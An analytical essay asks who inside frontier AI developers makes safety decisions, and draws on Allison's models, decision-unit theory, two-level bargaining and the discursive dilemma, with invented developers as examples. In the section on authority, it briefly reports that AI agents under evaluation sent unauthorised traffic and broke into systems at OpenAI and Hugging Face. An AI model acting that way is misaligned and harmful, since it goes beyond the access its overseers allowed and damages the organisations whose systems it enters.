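# Identifying which internal units of an AI developer make its safety decisions

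## The question and the decisions it concerns

Companies that build the most capable AI models make public promises about safety. A company may promise to test a model before release, to withhold it if the tests go badly, or to stop training until its protections improve. The promise comes from the company as a whole, but particular people and units inside it decide whether to keep it, and they often differ in what they know, what they want and what the rules allow them to do. An outsider needs to know who these people and units are before judging how likely the company is to keep its promise.

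A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. *California SB 53* (2025) sets more precise thresholds. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

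A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about what it will or will not do to limit the risks of its models. In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below them. They also agreed to assign roles and responsibilities for this work, and to be open about it except where openness would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

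Twelve companies then published safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and one gap they reported was that "it is not clear who has final decision or veto rights". They scored only documents, so a company may have assigned these rights internally, but an outsider still can't tell from its framework who holds them.

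News reports and the companies' own writing conflate a company with its people. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that "the four biggest AI labs" had endorsed a slower pace of development, but the views came from four executives. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* quotes Elon Musk's contribution on behalf of xAI: "Dario is right." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses "we" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for Anthropic in one paragraph and for AI companies at large in the next. In a sequel that November, he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

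The relevant belief could be his own, the directors', or that of the researchers who test the models, and these may differ. According to Axios reporting republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already thought that their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. "Many" is imprecise, but even a modest number of such employees would make "Anthropic believes" an incomplete description.

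### The decisions

The phrase "safety decision" covers at least seven kinds of decision. The first few are about whether to proceed with a training run, an internal use or a release. According to the summary of his proposals in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each of these.

- Starting or continuing a training run. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. "We recently decided" is how Amodei introduces the delay in the passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces, and the passage names no deciding person or body.
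- Using a model inside the company. Staff may work with a model well before any customer does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats internal deployment as a stage of its own, with a safety review before a model can enter it. Outsiders know far less about how developers make this choice than about releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).
- Releasing a model to outsiders. This is the decision that the public sees. Under the California law a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the moment of release, and a large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk.
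- Declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold. This looks like a measurement, but it determines how much protection the company owes. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a "High" rating calls for safeguards before deployment and a "Critical" rating calls for them during development as well. Thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" that come with no measurable condition, as Stelling and colleagues found, so somebody has to use judgement.
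- Accepting residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. It is rarely zero, and someone must accept it or refuse it.
- Amending the safety policy. Whoever can rewrite the rules can free the company from a promise without breaking it. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after one of its models had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported. California gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change together with its reasons.
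- Disclosing an incident. The State of California allows 15 days after a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The clock starts at discovery, which means that someone first has to recognise an event as an incident.

These decisions may be split among several units. A head of research might start training runs, a security chief might decide when an odd event has become an incident, and the directors might reserve policy changes for themselves. A single decision can also involve several bodies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

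The units that make these decisions also change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, a reader in August could not safely have relied on an organisation chart from June. A usable answer therefore names a unit, a decision and a date, whereas "OpenAI's leadership decides" names only a unit.

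### Six roles in one release

Several people take part in any large decision, and their roles are easy to confuse. Larkfield, a developer invented for this example, plans to release a new model on 1 June.

Larkfield's testing team spends three weeks with the model and provides evidence that it can help a moderately skilled attacker break into a company network, and that the safeguards stop about nine attempts in ten. A safety committee of senior staff reads the test report and recommends a month's delay to improve the safeguards. The chief executive weighs that recommendation against a rival's coming launch and decides to release the model on 1 June, to business customers only. In doing so, she accepts the remaining risk from the roughly one attempt in ten that the safeguards don't stop.

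On 28 May Larkfield's board reviews the decision to release the model. A board is the group of directors who oversee a company, and it normally appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Larkfield's board has the power to cancel the release, but it asks two questions and lets the decision stand. On the morning of 1 June engineers carry out the decision by opening access to the model. An hour later a spokesman announces that "Larkfield has concluded that the model is ready".

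Larkfield's safety committee did not agree to the release and had no power to hold it, but someone who read only the announcement would suppose that it had agreed. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside a developer can stop a training run or a release, as opposed to recommending a stop or requesting a delay. They compare this to the poll before a rocket launch, in which the controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. If Larkfield had run its release that way, the committee's advice would have been enough to stop it.

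When a decision is made matters as much as the rank of whoever makes it. If the board had met on 15 June, it could still have withdrawn access, but it could not have undone what an attacker had already learned. If Larkfield had published the model itself for anyone to download, the board could have reversed almost nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that decisions of that kind can be controlled only before the point of no return. They add that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. At Larkfield, a manager may have chosen in April which tests to run, and the committee could not have seen results from tests that nobody ran.

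That manager is part of a reporting line, the chain of managers to whom a unit answers and who set its budget, pay and tasks. If the testing team reports to the chief executive through the head of product, who wants the model released by June, its evidence may be toned down before it reaches the chief executive, even though the formal descriptions of the six roles would be the same.

### Authority on paper and in practice

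Formal authority is the right to decide under the written rules, while real authority is effective control over what the company decides, whoever holds that right. At Larkfield, the chief executive holds formal authority over releases. Suppose the safety committee had sent her twenty recommendations on releases in two years, and she had followed every one because she had no time to read test reports. The committee would have had real authority over those releases without the right to decide them. Conversely, a committee may hold a written veto but lack real authority because its chair expects to lose her post if she uses it.

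These cases can produce similar records. Twenty accepted recommendations may come from a committee that the chief executive trusts, or from one that has learned to recommend what she already wants. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". That is slightly too strict as a test of influence, since a committee known for rejecting proposals may never receive a reckless one. But they also ask developers to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which would capture some of the less visible influence.

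Real authority also depends on information. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but the company grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. A manager with the right to halt those evaluations in May would have had little reason to do so.

### Who needs to know

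Regulators need an answer that will stand up as evidence. In California, only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and the company pays the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Who made a decision inside the company still matters, because the same law excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the statement was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith. It is hard to judge good faith without asking who made the statement and what information they had. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, plans to compel testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Central's newsletter post *Incumbent Advantage*, and it will want to question the executives who made the decisions.

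It helps outside evaluators to know who can act on a finding and who controls what they may see. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. In each of these terms "OpenAI" means a particular unit, and an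 evaluator would want to know whether that is the unit whose work it is assessing.

Rival developers worry about something different, whether a promise will last. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on the others doing the same. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describe "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. A company that pauses because its rival has paused needs to know who at the rival can end the pause, and on what grounds. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that with Anthropic's delay, outsiders never saw the original start date and the company alone judges when its security is good enough. This objection does not depend on Anthropic's motives. A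 chief executive's word is also not always a reliable guide to what the company does later. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level access", and thezvi judges that the November agreements fall short of it, though they cover only a first phase.

Employees with a safety concern need to know whom to tell, and in California their legal protection can depend on whom they tell. California bars a frontier developer from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another such employee who has authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. A tester who confides in a colleague without that authority may fall outside this protection, although general whistleblower law still applies.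 Large developers must also run an anonymous channel and pass its reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, except to any officer or director the report accuses. If a release is due next week, a quarterly report may come too late, and the tester will need to find the person who can stop the release.

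## When a state can be treated as a single actor

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether to treat a state as a single actor, a problem much like the one that AI developers pose. Many theorists take phrases like "France wants" and "Washington decided" literally, treating the state as a unitary actor with one set of aims and one choice to make.

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is probably the best-known work to adopt this assumption. Waltz knew that it was false as a description, but he wanted to explain patterns that recur over centuries and under very different governments, such as the tendency of states to combine against whichever grows strongest. He left out internal politics because something that varies from one government to the next can't easily explain a pattern common to all of them. He assumed only that states want at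 least to survive and that no higher authority protects them. He took the method from economics, where theorists explain prices by treating each firm as one actor under competitive pressure and ignoring its departments.

Assuming that a state is a single actor produces predictions because it leaves little except the state's situation to explain what it does. Two states in the same position should behave alike, whoever governs them, and a state should change course when its position changes rather than when its cabinet changes. Similarly, an AI developer should abandon a pause once a rival pulls ahead, no matter who runs its safety team. That may well be right as a tendency, but Waltz did not claim to predict what one government would do in a given week, and whether a company will release a particular model in June is the same kind of question.

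### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet crews were installing nuclear missiles. President Kennedy spent a week consulting a group of advisers known as the ExCom, then announced a naval blockade of the island. In a 1969 article and his book *Essence of Decision* (1971), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations of this decision, each using a different model of government. He published a revised edition of the book with Philip Zelikow in 1999.

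Allison compared the problem to watching chess on a screen that shows only the pieces. A viewer would assume that one person was moving them, but after several games might suspect that separate departments controlled separate pieces and moved them by routine, or that several players with different aims were bargaining over every move.

Model I, the rational actor, is the unitary-actor assumption applied to a single decision. The analyst explains an act by finding a goal that the act was the best available way to achieve. On this account, the United States wanted the missiles out of Cuba without a nuclear war and had six options: do nothing, negotiate, approach Fidel Castro in secret, invade, bomb the missile sites, or blockade the island. Doing nothing would have made Kennedy's public warnings worthless. An invasion would have sent American troops against about 20,000 Soviet soldiers. The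 blockade was firm, left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and risked at worst a naval clash in the Caribbean, where the United States was much stronger.

An explanation of this kind fails if the decision-makers passed over an option they knew would serve the supposed goal better, or if the details of the act make no sense for that goal. For example, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two analysts of Soviet policy, rejected the idea that Khrushchev had sent the missiles only to defend Cuba, because a smaller number of medium-range missiles would have done that. But an analyst can nearly always rescue Model I by proposing another goal afterwards or calling the act a mistake. The test therefore works only if the evidence for the goal comes from somewhere other than the act itself.

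Under Model II, organisational process, leaders choose among actions their organisations already know how to carry out, using the information those organisations' routines supply. The analyst explains an act by identifying the routine behind it, and the best forecast is that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it did today. Allison used this model to explain when Kennedy learned of the missiles. On 4 October an intelligence committee decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the successful flight did not take place until 14 October. For part of those ten days, the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly.

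He explained the choice of a blockade in a similar way. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike against the missile sites alone. They left the details to the Air Force, whose planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to call for extensive bombing. In the second week of the crisis somebody checked and found that moving them took six days. This made a smaller strike possible, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

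An organisation would provide evidence against Model II if it did something at short notice without any plan, equipment or practice for it, or if a leader changed its routine simply by giving an order. The manager at Larkfield who chose which tests to run had the kind of influence Model II describes.

Under Model III, bureaucratic politics, a decision results from bargaining among officials whose different posts give them different concerns. To explain an act, the analyst must establish who took part, what each of them wanted, and how much power each had. In Allison's account, the military chiefs wanted to attack. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, first thought that the missiles hardly changed the military balance, then argued for a blockade as the mildest response that President Kennedy would accept. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor.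 By the time the president returned from a campaign trip on the second day, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, had formed a coalition. They were the advisers he trusted most.

Model III would be wrong about a case if the officials' views did not follow from their posts, or if one person's preference would have prevailed however the others bargained. McNamara and the military chiefs fit the model poorly, since they belonged to the same department but took opposite sides. Allison allowed for this by adding personality and past commitments to the model. These additions are realistic, but they make the model harder to refute, because one or the other can explain almost any position.

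### What the critics left standing

Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison had understated the power of the president. A president appoints the heads of departments, decides which of them get a hearing, and can dismiss them. Krasner argued that their bargaining shapes policy mainly where the president isn't paying attention. He also worried that if every policy is the result of bargaining, no elected leader is responsible for any of it. Both points carry over to a chief executive who picks the members of her own safety committee. She can't fairly blame its advice for a bad release, and an outsider shouldn't count its agreement as independent support.

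Later evidence about the crisis favours Krasner in one important respect. Kennedy's secret recordings of many of the ExCom's meetings show that on 27 October he was more willing than most of his advisers to trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. That evening his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and only a handful of the ExCom's members knew about it. Early accounts had described Kennedy as rejecting the trade. Anyone who assumed that the ExCom had settled the terms because it was the visible body would have been wrong. It is just as easy to assume wrongly that a company's safety committee makes its safety decisions because the committee has a name and a charter.

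In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the models' logic rather than their history. They asked what each model assumes about the number of actors, whether those actors share goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. The possible answers give twelve kinds of model. Model I belongs to the simplest kind, with one perfectly rational and fully informed actor, so it leaves out uncertainty about what other states can do and intend. Models II and III are harder to place because each mixes different assumptions. Model II seems to describe people with limited rationality and a common purpose, but Allison also wrote there about organisations with their own priorities and territorial ambitions. Model III includes misunderstandings and oversights, although its actors seem to be shrewd bargainers. Both models can therefore describe many actors with conflicting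 goals, limited rationality and incomplete information. When they do, a decision that fits one will often fit the other, so an analyst can't use it to tell which is right.

Bendor and Hammond also found several of the main propositions in Model II logically wrong, and thought Model III in some ways too complex. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that the revised edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

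Bendor and Hammond point out that people who want the same thing can still fail to act together, because each of them sees a different part of the situation. This point is especially useful for studying companies. OpenAI's delay in grasping what its agents' unauthorised traffic meant, for example, could have happened even if nobody wanted to hide anything. An analyst who looks only for conflicts of interest may mistake a failure of communication for the result of a bargain.

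Allison's method has lasted better than his models. Bendor and Hammond credit him with showing how to state rival explanations openly, so that evidence can count for or against them. Suppose a developer postpones a release by five weeks. If the postponement followed a rival's announcement and the test results had not changed, a strategic calculation is the likelier explanation. If the company's standard round of testing takes five weeks, routine may be enough to explain it. If the sales team got an early release to large customers in exchange for the delay, a bargain probably explains it. An analyst who writes down these expectations before looking at the evidence is less likely to read her own assumptions into it.

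### The ultimate decision unit

An analyst still needs to know which explanation to try for which decision. Sometimes a president decides alone, sometimes a committee does, and sometimes several bodies can each block the others. Hermann and Hermann (1989), in *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How*, proposed telling these cases apart by identifying the "ultimate decision unit" for a given issue at a given time. This unit can commit or withhold the government's resources, and nobody else in the government can overtly reverse its position without significant consequences, which the others are normally unwilling to accept.

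In a company, a decision unit is the person, group or set of groups that can commit the company's resources on a matter and whose decision others in the company cannot readily reverse. Hermann and Hermann point out that a senior body may delegate a decision, or may approve one without seriously reviewing it or considering alternatives. In either case, the junior unit is the decision unit. If Larkfield's board approves all of the chief executive's release decisions after a question or two, the chief executive is the decision unit for releases.

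Hermann and Hermann distinguish three types of unit:

- A predominant leader is one person who can make the choice and stifle opposition. They cite a remark attributed to Abraham Lincoln, who told his cabinet that the vote was eleven to one and that the one had won.
- A single group contains everyone whose agreement is necessary, and its members decide together, face to face. They don't have to be unanimous or equal, and the group doesn't need any legal standing.
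- Multiple autonomous actors are separate people or bodies, none of which can act without at least some of the others, and there is no authority over them that can settle their disputes. Hagan, Everts and colleagues, in *Foreign Policy by Coalition*, use the shorter name "coalition". The standard example is a government of several parties, each of which can bring the government down by leaving.

A group and a coalition can look identical from outside, but *Resolve, Accept or Avoid Effects of Group Conflict* offers a test for telling them apart. If cabinet ministers can form or change their positions without consulting anyone outside the room, the cabinet is a single group. By the same test, a company's release committee is closer to a coalition if the head of security has to consult her department before she can agree to anything.

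The classification depends on how a unit behaves as well as on its type. Hermann and Hermann call a unit self-contained if it is a leader who isn't open to contrary advice, a group that agrees quickly, or a coalition whose members each try to shut the others out of power, because outside pressure then has little effect on what the unit does. If the leader is open to contrary advice, the group keeps arguing, or the coalition's members accept one another's right to a share of power, the analyst also has to study the people and events around the unit.

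An analyst can safely treat a state as a single actor when one person decides and nobody can reverse the decision, provided that the analyst uses that person's aims rather than a general "national interest". This is nearly as safe when a group agrees immediately. It is misleading when a coalition is divided, because the result may be a deadlock that no member wanted.

Hermann and Hermann classify a case with a sequence of 14 questions. They first ask whether the government has a leader who could decide the matter regardless of opposition, and then whether that leader actually does so. The second point depends on whether he takes an interest in foreign policy, whether the problem is critical or one he is known to care about, whether he stays involved after setting the general direction, and whether he gives anyone else a veto. If no leader qualifies, they look for one group with final authority,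 either because the subject is its responsibility or because of its position in a chain of command. They also check that the group includes everyone whose support is essential, even a foreign government. If no group qualifies either, the unit is probably a coalition.

Who makes the decisions can differ by subject and by date within one country. The researchers found that in Switzerland the defence ministry decided defence questions, while the finance ministry and the national bank had to agree on international finance. In the Soviet Union, Khrushchev made the decisions until October 1964, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, made them after that.

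Hermann and Hermann then tested whether the type of unit affects what governments do, using 5,185 foreign policy events from 25 countries between 1959 and 1968. They asked one specialist on each country how its government worked and which groups dealt with which issues, since it is often impossible to know who made a particular decision. They inferred the likely unit for each event from the answers. They expected self-contained units to act more extremely than open ones, and single groups to act more extremely than leaders or coalitions, partly because experiments had shown that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes.

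The hostility results matched the predictions. On a scale from 1 (friendly) to 3 (hostile), single groups averaged 2.04, leaders 1.84 and coalitions 1.70, and self-contained units were more hostile than open ones. Self-contained leaders and groups again went to extremes in committing resources. Coalitions whose members were at odds committed less than cooperative ones (2.09 against 2.40 on a four-point scale), as deadlock would produce. Contrary to the predictions, groups that could agree quickly relied more on diplomacy, and less on economic or military means, than groups that kept arguing.

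These effects are small. The sums of squares in their tables imply that the type of unit and its condition together account for only about 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in each measure. The statistical tests also treat thousands of events as independent, although many come from the same government under the same leader. The measures are indirect too. Hermann and Hermann inferred whether a coalition was at odds from how controversial its issues were, and noted that a direct measure would have been better. They also expected closer study of particular decisions to reveal more groups and coalitions and fewer predominant leaders. Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, later used the framework for comparative case studies, which is probably the better use of it.

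So the 1989 study is weak evidence for how a given type of unit will behave. The 14 questions are still useful, because an outsider can answer many of them. The expected bias towards predominant leaders could also affect studies of AI developers, since their chief executives are much easier to observe than their committees.

### Bargaining with a board behind you

Some decisions also depend on another organisation. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game in which leaders bargain with foreign governments while also needing approval at home. He calls this approval ratification, whether it is a formal vote or the support of people who could wreck the deal.

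Putnam starts from the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, some officials had already wanted the measure but could not get it past their colleagues, and foreign pressure helped them win. The unitary-actor assumption can't describe this because it gives West Germany a single preference about the stimulus, when its officials disagreed.

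His central concept is the win-set, the set of all agreements that the people at home would ratify. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Larger win-sets therefore make an agreement more likely, but a negotiator with a large win-set is also easier to press for concessions, since the other side knows how much she could accept.

Suppose that Larkfield and Ostrey, another invented developer, are negotiating a joint pause in training, and that each company's board must ratify the length. Larkfield wants a long pause to repair its safeguards, and its board will ratify anything of at least 4 weeks. Ostrey wants a short pause because it is low on money, and its board will ratify anything up to 12 weeks. The win-sets overlap from 4 to 12 weeks. If the two chief executives choose the midpoint, the pause lasts 8 weeks. If each company's gain is the number of weeks by which the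 deal beats the worst one its board would have accepted, each gains 4.

If Larkfield's board resolves before the talks to reject any pause shorter than 10 weeks, the overlap shrinks to between 10 and 12 weeks and the midpoint moves to 11. The table shows this case and an even tougher demand, with Larkfield's gain always counted from its original minimum of 4 weeks.

| Larkfield's board demands | Ostrey's board accepts | Overlap | Agreed pause | Larkfield's gain | Ostrey's gain |
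|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 weeks | Up to 12 weeks | 4 to 12 | 8 weeks | 4 | 4 |
| At least 10 weeks | Up to 12 weeks | 10 to 12 | 11 weeks | 7 | 1 |
| At least 14 weeks | Up to 12 weeks | None | No pause | 0 | 0 |

Larkfield's chief executive does better in the second row because she has less freedom. She can truthfully say that she would accept 8 weeks but her board would not. Thomas Schelling made the same point about tied hands in 1960. The third row shows the danger, because the companies agree on no pause even though both boards would originally have ratified one. The example assumes that the companies split the difference, but real bargaining could settle anywhere in the overlap.

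The tactic works only if Ostrey believes that Larkfield's board really decides. If the board has approved everything its chief executive has brought to it, Ostrey can ignore the resolution. Wrongly assuming that a chief executive decides also does harm. She may promise 8 weeks in good faith and then find that her board insists on 10. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from breaking a promise on purpose. The other company may be unable to tell the difference unless it knows who made the final decision.

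Ratification may constrain leaders less than Putnam's theory suggests. *The ratification premium* belongs to a line of research on how even democratic leaders get round domestic constraints, such as by making deals with other elites or shaping a policy so that voters can't easily hold them to account. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research to challenge Putnam's picture of leaders who must make concessions and build coalitions at home. A chief executive can get round her board in similar ways. She might describe a pause as a scheduling matter and never put it to the board, or win over two influential directors before the meeting.

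### Where companies differ from states

What these theories say about hierarchy applies reasonably well to companies. In both states and companies, senior people depend on information and options that their juniors prepare, one person negotiates agreements that others can reject, and formal rank doesn't reliably show who decides. AI developers also clearly face competitive pressure similar to what Waltz described, but unlike his states, companies are subject to courts and regulators that can enforce or forbid agreements.

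The comparison is weaker on ownership. Nobody can buy a state, but investors can replace a company's directors, refuse it money, or sell it to a buyer who never made its promises. The decision unit may therefore extend beyond the company's staff. Hermann and Hermann similarly found that the unit for economic questions in the Philippines consisted of the president "and the Americans". An investor or a supplier of computing power could hold a comparable position at an AI developer.

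People can also leave a company more easily than a government, and take more with them. An official who resigns after losing an argument over foreign policy can't take part of the army with her, but a group of researchers can take their skills to a rival. Hermann and Hermann list withholding the resources a decision requires as one way to block it. If enough key researchers threaten to leave, they may therefore have a veto, even if no charter gives them one.

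A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, whereas the cabinet members in Krasner's argument could not dismiss the president who had appointed them. His argument therefore fits a chief executive's power over her safety committee but not her relationship with her board, which she normally depends on for her job. The directors may depend on her instead if she chose them or controls enough votes to remove them. An analyst should find out who appoints the board before classifying her as a predominant leader.

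## How organisations come to act as one, and when they do not

After finding a company's decision unit, an investigator still has to explain how several people's views became one decision. Some philosophers argue that a company can hold beliefs and act on them, much as a person does. Many economists and sociologists think that "the company decided" is shorthand for something else, such as a bargain among people who still disagree or the choice of whoever understood the problem.

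### The company as an agent

The philosopher Peter French argued in an influential 1979 article, "The Corporation as a Moral Person", that companies are agents. He wanted to explain how a company could intend anything when it can act only through its staff. His answer was the corporate internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and levels showing who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement that the directors vote. Others are the company's basic policies, because French thought a company acts for its own reasons when an act carries out its established policy.

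Suppose three of Larkfield's directors vote for a safety policy, one out of conviction, another to please a regulator and the third to burden a smaller rival. On French's account, Larkfield's reason is whatever connects the policy to the aims the company has already adopted, and it need not be any of these motives. Similarly, an engineer who opens access to a model without approval has not made a decision for Larkfield, although the law may still hold the company responsible.

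The philosopher John Danley objected that French's structure does not reflect how companies really make decisions. This is a serious problem for anyone using it to find who holds power. If senior staff settle each release in a private chat and the directors vote afterwards, the directors are the decision-makers under French's structure. French could count the chat as part of the structure, but if he included every informal habit, the structure could no longer be used to separate authorised decisions from unauthorised ones. It is therefore a better guide to which acts count as the company's than to who brought them about.

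Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a different view in *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it has beliefs about the world, has goals, and can act on both. A group qualifies if its way of making decisions gives it a reasonably consistent set of beliefs and goals over time. This can be difficult to achieve, because people whose individual beliefs are consistent can still produce an inconsistent set when they vote.

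### One committee, two decisions

Suppose Larkfield's policy is to withhold a model if it has crossed a capability threshold and the safeguards are inadequate, and to release it otherwise. Three members of the safety committee consider a new model.

| | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should Larkfield withhold the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
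| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member has applied the policy correctly, the majority has not, because it accepts both conditions for withholding the model but rejects withholding it.

Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) repeats an example in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. If the judges vote on the outcome, the defendant gets a retrial by two votes to one, even though a majority rejects each ground. Legal scholars had already noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers call its general form the discursive dilemma.

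Larkfield's committee could vote in two ways. Under a conclusion-based rule, members vote only on whether to withhold the model, and Larkfield releases it by two votes to one. Under a premise-based rule, members vote on the threshold and the safeguards, and the policy then determines whether to withhold the model. Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so Larkfield withholds it. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the voting rule determined what the company did. More thorough discussion would not settle which rule to use. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that a group can debate the premises together and then vote on either the premises or the conclusion.

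List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of members' views, gives every member equal weight, and treats every question in the same way. A premise-based rule avoids this result by treating questions differently, since members vote on the premises but not on the conclusion. A company that lets its chief executive decide alone avoids it by not giving members equal weight.

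List and Pettit also use the dilemma to argue that groups are agents in their own right, since two committees whose members hold identical views can reach opposite decisions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that does not support this argument. It concludes that the dilemma matters for how people should design institutions but does not show that groups have minds. An investigator can accept that conclusion and still ask who designed the decision rule.

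The dilemma is probably uncommon in small committees. If each of the three members were equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of opinions, independently of the others, 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9 per cent, would produce it. Real members read the same test report and talk to each other, so their opinions are likely to be more alike than this calculation assumes. But members are most likely to divide in this way when a release decision is close.

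A premise-based rule also gives members a reason to misreport their opinions. B thinks Larkfield should release the model but can see that honest voting will lead the company to withhold it. If B votes that the model has not crossed the threshold, only A votes that it has, and Larkfield releases the model. The minutes then record a finding that two of the three members believe to be false. Nobody can gain by misreporting under a conclusion-based rule, but in this case Larkfield has no coherent explanation for its decision. If it published the majority view on each question, readers would see that its own policy required it to withhold the model.

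Companies can use a premise-based rule without holding votes. One unit rates the model's capabilities, another judges the safeguards, and a written policy determines what follows from their findings. The staff who assign a "High" rating may then have more influence than their rank suggests. But if the chief executive makes her own overall judgement, the units' findings are only advice.

### The firm as a coalition

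The members of Larkfield's committee disagree about the facts, but they might all want the same thing. By contrast, Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described a company as a coalition whose members have no consistent set of shared goals. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their starting point: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not."

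The members of a coalition need a reason to cooperate. Money is one, but Cyert and March thought commitments about policy were at least as important. Gibbons gives the example of a dean who wins over most of a business school's faculty by promising to favour some fields over others. A safety commitment can begin in the same way. Suppose Larkfield's founders recruited a group of well-known safety researchers by promising four weeks of outside testing before every release. The public will read this promise as a statement of Larkfield's intentions, but the founders also made it to secure the researchers' cooperation. Other managers may see less reason to keep it once those researchers have left.

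Bargains like this leave many disagreements in place. Companies live with them in several ways, which Cyert and March called the quasi-resolution of conflict. One way, according to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on organisational conflict, is to let each department make its own decisions and pursue its own goals. Another is to keep slack (more money, staff or time than the work requires), so that departments have less to fight over. A company can also attend to its goals one at a time. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, give the example of a firm under pressure both to "smooth production" and to "satisfy consumers", which deals with the first demand and then the second.

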